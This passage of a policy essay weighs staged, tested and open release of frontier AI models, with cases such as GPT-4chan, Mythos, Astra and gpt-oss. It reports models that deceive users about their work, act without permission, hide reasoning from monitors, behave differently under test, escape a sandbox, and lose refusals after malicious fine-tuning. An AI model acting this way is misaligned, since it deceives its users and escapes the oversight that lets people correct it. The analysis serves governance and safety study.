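- How: the developer should maintain a release as it would maintain software. Users need a public way to report faults, and the developer should tell them when it changes or retires the model.

At each stage, the developer would either share more or share with more people, and it should move to the next stage only when the model meets certain conditions. For example, the developer should open a model to the public only after people have had enough time to analyse it and it has met a safety standard.

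The conditions for moving to the next stage matter more than the stages themselves. A developer that has promised only to wait six months can discover a serious problem in the second month and still release the model in the seventh. Stated conditions also help people waiting for access tell whether the developer is holding back for safety or for business reasons.

Staging can be useful even when a developer intends to publish the weights eventually. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that staged release lets developers and defenders see how people adopt the model at each step. But publishing the weights is irreversible, so the earlier steps have to provide enough evidence to justify it.

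In 2024, companies' safety policies said little about staged or restricted access. OpenAI's policy mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties, but not how it would decide whom to trust. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) therefore proposed that companies adopt "responsible access policies". The central tool is a table whose columns are four kinds of access: a chat page, an API for queries, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. The rows are four groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public.

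For each of the 16 combinations, the company records whether there is strong evidence that access would be safe and useful, whether more research is needed, or whether the risks might outweigh the benefits. It tests the model separately under each kind of access, because people may be able to do more with a model they can fine-tune. It also estimates how much skill, time and money each group has. If the evidence is unclear, it can first offer the model on a trial basis through a closely monitored API. The company commits in advance to which results would lead it to extend or withdraw access.

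This is better than asking whether to release a model, because some of the 16 decisions are much easier than others. A company might be confident about giving the public a chat page and an auditor a fine-tuning API, but have no idea whether to publish the weights. But Kembery and Reed admit there is little evidence on how risks differ between kinds of access. A company that fills in its own table also has a financial reason to be optimistic.

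Another problem with the weights column is that the four groups aren't really separate, because a file meant for researchers can reach the public. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* limited the weights to researchers, with a public release to follow soon, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, before that release. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that some people used the leaked model to make deepfake pornography of celebrities.

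Since Stability AI was about to publish the weights anyway, the leak probably only made this abuse happen sooner, but it did deprive the company of the time that staging was meant to provide. Meta gave researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA case by case, and those leaked too, within about a week. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicts that such leaks will be frequent, because the files are fairly small and people can share them without leaving a trace.

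Outsiders can get into a hosted model too. The newsletter *AI #165* reported that unauthorised users from an online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. But a developer can shut intruders out of its servers, which it can't do once someone has a copy of the model's weights. Leaks are therefore a strong objection to gated downloads and a much weaker one to structured access.

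### A head start for defenders

Staged release gives a developer time to learn about its model, and it can also give other people time to prepare. This matters most for dual-use models, which help both attackers and defenders. For example, criminals could use a model that finds software flaws to break into a bank's systems, but if the bank gets the model first, it can find and repair flaws before they do.

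*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this idea with a bank and an attacker. At first, only the bank can use the AI to search its software for flaws, and it repairs any it finds. When this exclusive window closes, the attacker can search too, and needs to find only one flaw the bank missed.

How well the bank uses the window depends on its liability, the share of the damage from a breach that it has to pay for. If most of the damage falls on customers, the bank has less reason to spend money on repairs. But Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry to find one first, and the bank's extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents.

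Strong incentives work better during the window because the attacker can't start then. A longer window therefore justifies liability at least as high as a shorter one does, and if the window is long enough, full liability is best, at least for a bank that starts with few flaws. Making someone else pay can have the opposite effect on defence. In another paper, Gans examines AI providers' liability and finds that compensation weakens defence and raises attackers' profits (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, 2026).

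During the window, everyone else has to wait, including people who want the AI for something that has nothing to do with security. The more valuable their access is, the shorter the window should be. Depending on how these considerations balance, it can be best to withhold the AI, stage its release or release it immediately. Better AI makes staging worthwhile in more situations, but the windows don't necessarily need to be longer, probably in part because a better AI also helps the bank finish sooner.

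An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how all three policies can come out best. It leaves out liability and uses a simpler formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A window gives defenders a head start only if they finish protecting themselves before the public release and before attackers get a comparable model somewhere else. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of m per month, attackers find a substitute at a rate of s per month, and the window lasts t months. If these rates stay constant, the chance that defenders finish in time is:

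m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Suppose defenders need four months on average, so m is 1/4, and attackers need 12 months, so s is 1/12. If the defenders finish in time, they prevent $100 million of damage, and each month of delay costs everyone else $5 million.

| Window (illustrative) | Chance that defenders finish in time | Expected damage prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
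| None | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 months | 47% | $47 million | $15 million | $32 million |
| 6 months | 65% | $65 million | $30 million | $35 million |
| 12 months | 74% | $74 million | $60 million | $14 million |

Six months is the best of these choices. Another six months would add only nine percentage points, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first no matter how long the developer waits. If each month of delay cost $30 million instead, no delay would be worth its cost, so the developer should release the model immediately. If wide access did as much harm as good, delay would cost nothing, so the developer should withhold the model indefinitely.

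The result also depends on how soon attackers can get a substitute from a rival. If that took only four months, the chance of success with a six-month window would fall from 65 to 48 per cent, and a three-month window would be better. Competition therefore shortens a head start and reduces its value, but does not necessarily make it worthless.

### Who benefits from the wait

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some evidence on the effects of early access. It studied 13 large US firms that received Mythos early through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and compared them mainly with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the comparison firms, the US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell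 by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. If a firm discloses two or three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share automatically falls by about this much. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, which was a reasonable fear. They are weaker evidence that early access has prevented attacks, though some of the repaired flaws might otherwise have been exploited later.

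Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the repairs. According to a column on interest.co.nz, companies can take months or years to update their software, much of which runs on old systems. If so, a window that gives a software company enough time to write a repair may be much too short for its customers to install it.

Critics of restricted access object that it favours insiders. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, got no access to Mythos. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the code of firms Anthropic selected for access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, but found about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Their shift to other code may have helped some of the firms that Anthropic left out.

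Smaller companies may have more to complain about. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman said that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to Mythos. Starting with the largest software makers makes sense because everyone who uses their products benefits from the repairs, but it doesn't help a small bank with software it wrote itself. A developer could reduce the unfairness by letting organisations apply under published criteria, as in the middle ring that Liang and colleagues describe, instead of choosing them privately. But the developer may not be allowed to do this. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos.

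Shevlane has a more general answer to the worry that restricted access concentrates power. Giving everyone a model lets them use it as they like, but gives them no say over how others use it. Many AI tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. An employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance, even if the software is free. This argument is convincing for surveillance but less so for cyber defence, where a small bank could protect itself with the same model as a large one.

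Commey raises a harder problem, which is that restriction may delay defenders more than attackers. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a similar foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, they get more time with the technology than the people the restriction was supposed to protect.

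This doesn't prove that developers should publish the weights. Publishing them would also help amateurs, whom restriction does stop because they have few other ways to get such a model. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, came out best under some assumptions. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the main danger is many unskilled attackers, and weakest when it is a few capable ones.

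As with GPT-2, rivals also limit how long restricting a model can work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Yet Solaiman says serious research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years. A developer with a small lead may therefore have to choose between moving to full release early and continuing to restrict capabilities people can get elsewhere.

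### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that she had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates about whether to release their newest models. They said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed some unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control. Some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones.

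The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say how many employees shared these doubts. But employees have little obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of products their employers want to sell, and several said they feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

A company that keeps a model to itself can still let outsiders benefit from it. One suggestion in Mills's report was to sell products for fields such as science and mathematics while the most powerful models stay inside the company. Shevlane's chapter describes a precedent from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when DeepMind gave biologists the protein structures that its AlphaFold 2 model had predicted, without letting them use the model.

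The main objection to relying on restricted access is that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios. The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models. Events earlier in the year support this objection. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the AI-driven cyberattacks of that summer, on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from models that companies were still developing or testing. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented these attacks.

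Structured access was designed to prevent misuse, and it is much less useful against a model that causes harm while its own developer is running it. If the developer keeps such a model internal, fewer outsiders can find its faults, and only the company can use its full abilities. A small group of outside auditors could help with both problems, but they would need reliable tests. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A developer that has promised to widen access once a model passes its safety tests would then have trouble knowing whether it had really passed.

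## The case for testing and disclosure before release

If a developer widens access as its model passes tests, the tests need to be good and outsiders need a way to check that the model passed. Supporters of testing and disclosure care more about this than about whether a release is open or restricted. They think a developer should look for serious harms its model could cause, address what it finds, and publish the results by the time others get access.

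A developer knows far more about its new model than anyone else does. If the developer publishes nothing, customers can't judge whether the model suits their purposes, and critics can't point out a test it forgot. Disclosure also gives a developer a reason to test properly, because others will see careless work.

### From a feared harm to a decision

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe safety engineering as a loop. Engineers assess a product's risks, choose measures to reduce them, and then assess the product again. For an AI model, the process has roughly seven steps, which OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks help to illustrate:

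1. Threat: the developer describes a possible harm precisely enough to test for it, such as a criminal using the model to break into a bank. The main danger at this point is overlooking something, so Gipiškis and colleagues suggest using experienced specialists and checklists.
2. Test: testers try to get the model to do the dangerous parts of the task, with the tools a real attacker would have. If they don't try hard, a dangerous model can look safe.
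3. Threshold: the developer compares the results with a level of ability that calls for action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
4. Safeguard: the developer adds protections to match. OpenAI requires them before release for a model at the High level, and already during development for one at the Critical level.
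5. Retest: testers attack the model again with the safeguards switched on.
6. Decision: someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.
7. Publication: the developer reports what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

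The developer should set the threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could set the threshold just above its model's score. In early guidance, the UK government told companies to specify thresholds in advance, commit to measures for each one, and be prepared to pause if those measures weren't in place.

Gipiškis and colleagues consider the decision the hardest step, because it requires moral as well as technical judgement. A test may show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how much risk potential victims should bear. They argue that neither the safety team nor its managers should settle this alone, and that both should find out how much risk society considers acceptable. In older industries, engineers can often look up the answer in a standard that legislators have approved. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, and OpenAI's process leaves the decision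 to its executives.

### What a system card has to contain

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card or a system card. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that would include how well a model worked for different groups of people. System cards also cover the filters and other software around the model, and have become much longer. A developer can publish one even for a model that the public can't use, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

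A long card can still leave out what a reader needs to check the decision. Suppose it says that a model failed to complete a simulated cyberattack. To know whether this is reassuring, an outsider would need to learn:

- which version the developer tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- how many attempts the model got, with which tools, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities
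- what result would have counted as dangerous, and when the developer decided this
- which tests went badly
- who did the testing, and whether the developer could edit their conclusions
- who approved the release, and why they accepted the remaining risk

For open-weight models, the card should also cover versions that outsiders might alter.

The number of trials matters because a few clean results prove little. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30 clean trials, the model could still fail nearly one time in ten. After 3,000, the limit is about one in 1,000, but a model that does a million tasks a day could still fail on about 1,000 of them. These limits apply only if the trials resemble what users will ask for.

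Developers can't publish everything, since a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. They can let an outside evaluator see the details and publish its own conclusion, but then readers have to know how independent the evaluator was.

### Models that came out before their cards

Several major models came out in 2025 without these documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

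On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not yet published the results. The model card is dated 20 August.

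Google's explanation is weak, because calling a model experimental doesn't make it less capable. OpenAI's was better, because a model weaker than those already available probably adds little risk, and long reports on every minor model would waste effort. But outsiders need at least a few test results to confirm that a model is minor.

If the companies had done the tests, as Google and Hendrycks said they had, the missing documents didn't necessarily make the models more dangerous. But without the documents, outsiders couldn't check the companies' work in the first weeks after release, when a warning would have been most useful.

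### What the law requires

Laws have since turned part of this norm into a duty. The table shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | What developers must disclose, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | A public transparency report by the time of release; large developers also publish a safety framework and review it yearly | In force since January 2026 |
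| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | A public transparency report and, from large developers, a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | A public summary of the training data; companies that sign the code's safety chapter also send regulators a risk report before release | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

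In California, developers must publish a transparency report by the time they make a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this applies to all frontier developers, not only large ones, and that the report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

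A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. This makes it harder for a company to quietly loosen its rules when a model is about to break them.

SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), large developers must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Unlike system cards, these summaries aren't public. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

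New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. New York could therefore become stricter than California without passing another law.

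The EU's rules cover more models than California's. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and they can use the code of practice to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The EU's rules may therefore give regulators more information than California's do, though they guarantee the public less.

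None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Analysts for the California State Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch". Under SB 53, a developer can release a model it admits is risky if it describes the risk honestly and follows its own framework. It can also publish the report at the same time as the model, which gives outsiders no time to object. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because the release can't be undone if a reader finds a mistake the next day.

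The laws would have dealt with only some of the excuses from 2025. SB 53 has no exception for experimental releases of frontier models. But a company can still say that a model isn't a frontier model, and outsiders will struggle to check this unless the company publishes how much computing power it used.

### OpenAI halts a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even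 when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, described the release as delayed, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it and would work on making later models safer.

This is good evidence that tests can change what a company does, since OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product that was better at the work customers pay for. Comparing models with their predecessors had made each larger version of GPT-2 look like a small step, but here it showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less trustworthy than the model before it, which a test of ability alone would have missed.

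Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to determine how companies make such decisions, and independent oversight of them.

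Disclosure laws do little to help here. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company doesn't need one. Yet other developers could learn a lot from a detailed account of why a model failed.

### The rules of November 2026

On the day it halted the release, OpenAI also published guidelines on "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. Unlike a system card, which can list results without explaining why they justify release, a safety case has to connect the evidence to the conclusion, so critics can challenge the weakest step.

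OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

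OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out rules for three stages of a model's life. To move to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives a detailed account:

- Research: the model trains and works in a closed environment without internet access. OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
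- Staff use: employees try the model in their real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor.
- Release: OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks, and publishes a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alarms that its monitoring raised during staff use.

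These rules followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models got out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review just before launch would not have covered it.

Another incident shows why the speed of a shutdown matters. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

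The company still sets these rules for itself, and its own staff carry out the reviews. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the arrangement gives them less access than employees have, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators equal access.

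### What tests and warnings can't do

If developers choose their own tests, a company that wants to launch can avoid the ones its model would fail. An honest company can also mislead itself. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. The company should check the improvement with tests it didn't use in training, preferably ones somebody else wrote.

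Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 3,000 trials without misbehaviour provide almost no evidence of how it behaves in real use, and another 3,000 of the same kind won't help. One way OpenAI addresses this is by replaying records of real work its staff did with Codex to see what the new model does. These replays should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, though they can only cover the sort of work that staff already do.

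Testing one copy of a model may not be enough. Baronchelli's research suggests that a group of AI agents can behave differently depending on its size, and that tests of each agent alone don't always predict how the group will behave. This matters when a company sets 10,000 agents to work together, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

The disclosure laws also leave out small developers. GPT-J, the model Kilcher fine-tuned into GPT-4chan, took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train, several thousand times less than SB 53's threshold. The exemption is reasonable because a hobbyist can't afford a large company's testing programme and a small model usually can't cause a catastrophe. But California's legislators acknowledged in the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and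 require further legislation.

For smaller harms, such as harassment or fraud, a model card is often the only safeguard, and it works only if readers follow it. People downloaded GPT-4chan, for example, despite its frank card.

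## The case for open release

Even with system cards and approved evaluators, most people still rely on what a developer chooses to show them. Supporters of open release want developers to publish a model's weights, so that anyone with the equipment can examine the model, change it and run it without asking permission.

Supporters of open release had to defend their position in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American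 AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI had signed later. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US still had no blanket ban by mid-October.

### What supporters expect from openness

The signatories argue that many people examining a model will find more faults than one company can. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

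The letter supports this by comparing open-weight models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read a program's source code and work out what it will do, but *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can yet analyse a model that thoroughly, even with the weights. And if outsiders find a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, people who want to exploit it can keep using the old version.

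The argument from research is stronger. Closed developers regularly retire their models, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that safety filters can make some studies impossible, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech. Releasing the weights solves both problems. But tracing where a model got its biases requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that disclosed its data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

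Supporters also expect more competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which a start-up saves by building on the published weights. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban on open weights would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). But open weights probably won't reduce the market power of the few companies that make AI chips, such as Nvidia. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, may be right about open release, but he isn't a neutral judge of it.

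People who have the weights can also adapt a model to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, likewise called in 2025 for "models of various sizes that can enable applications of AI at every scale".

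However, a free licence doesn't supply the computers or the skills, as Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In Mozilla's survey, even among developers who have both, open models reach working products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Krikorian's examples also involve modest models that hardly anyone wants to restrict. They are good reasons to keep most models open, but they have little bearing on whether to publish the most capable ones.

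The last argument is that open release spreads power more widely. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that as more people get their information through a few such models, this becomes a decision that others should share in. Anyone who has the weights can change what the model does. That includes people who want its help with a crime, which is the main objection to open weights.

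Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". According to *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026), he disputes that openness inherently makes AI safer and wants mandatory safety tests for powerful models, open or closed. So the two sides mostly disagree about how to tell when a model is too dangerous to publish.

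### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for this. One of the 25 authors was Percy Liang, who had co-written the letter condemning GPT-4chan. Their method estimates an open model's marginal risk in six steps:

1. **Threat.** Say who might do what, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency need separate analyses.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
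3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Compare what people can do with the open model against what they can do with a search engine, older software or a closed model.
5. **Ease of new defences.** Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the answer takes for granted, so that others can dispute it.

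People often skip the comparison in step 4. In October 2023, researchers at MIT studied what someone could learn from an open model about causing a pandemic, and concluded that the world should avoid the spread of such weights. They hadn't checked how much of the information was already on the internet. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary of their paper, RAND and OpenAI then ran studies that did check, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

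The paper applied all six steps to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. It judged the added risk from software that finds security flaws to be low, because hackers had long used automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. It judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned open model let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and defences were poor.

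These answers can quickly become outdated. In 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable in biology, so the reassuring studies of earlier models now provide little evidence about the risks of newer ones. The conclusion about security flaws is even more outdated, given what Mythos and Astra can do. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the method itself can't weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen threats. Bateman and colleagues add that the result depends on the baseline, and that there is no agreed way to choose one.

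### GPT-4chan, step by step

GPT-4chan is a useful test because Kilcher defended its release by challenging a critic to name a harm that existing models and tools didn't already allow.

The threat is fairly clear. Someone could use the model to flood a forum with abuse or to harass people. The most likely culprits are amateurs who can program a little, since an organised group could train its own model. The existing risk was high, at least on 4chan, where people wrote plenty of abuse by hand. Anyone could also download GPT-J and the archive of posts for free. 4chan's existing defences were weak enough for ten bots to write over a tenth of a day's posts. Other sites moderate much more strictly, and Kilcher didn't test whether his model's posts would get past their moderation.

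Kilcher and his critics disagreed about the added risk. Kurenkov replied that a ready-made model saves labour. That matters even though Kilcher was probably right about what people *could* do, because harm depends on what people actually do, and they do more of what is easy. Kapoor and colleagues count ease of use as an added risk when they discuss intimate images, and by the same standard Kurenkov's objection counts against GPT-4chan.

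How much the release helped abusers depends on numbers that nobody collected. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it. Suppose, for illustration, that each download was by a different person and one in 100 of them wanted to run abusive bots. If 12 of those 14 people would otherwise have fine-tuned GPT-J themselves, the release added two bot operators, but if only two would have, it added 12. The real share of ill-intentioned downloaders could be ten times higher or lower, and copies of the model were circulating elsewhere. But Kilcher withheld the code for the bots, so the download may have saved abusers less work than Kurenkov feared.

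Researchers could develop new defences by using the model to help detect hate speech, but this didn't require a public download. Compared with publishing nothing, the open download had a real research benefit and an added risk that was probably small. It had almost no extra benefit over sharing the weights on request, but still carried the same sort of risk.

The framework shows that Kilcher's challenge was incomplete, though not that his release did much harm. He assumed that the labour he saved people made no difference. Bateman and colleagues, who are otherwise fairly relaxed about open models, describe small models built to do harm as a known but neglected problem.

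### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what Kilcher had assumed. Developers of open models usually report how often the model refuses harmful requests, but that is a poor guide to what it will do after someone alters it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and several Chinese open-weight models.

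The model's refusals almost disappeared, without much loss of ability. Its safety training therefore offered little protection against a determined attacker, and the case for release had to rest on what the model was unable to do. The results were:

- **Biology, OpenAI's tests.** The altered model did worse than o3 on every test but one, where it was a point ahead. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, often by a small margin.
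- **Biology, outside tests.** On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 and some three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.
- **Cybersecurity.** It did worse than o3 on all the tests. Neither model completed any of the simulated attacks on networks without hints.

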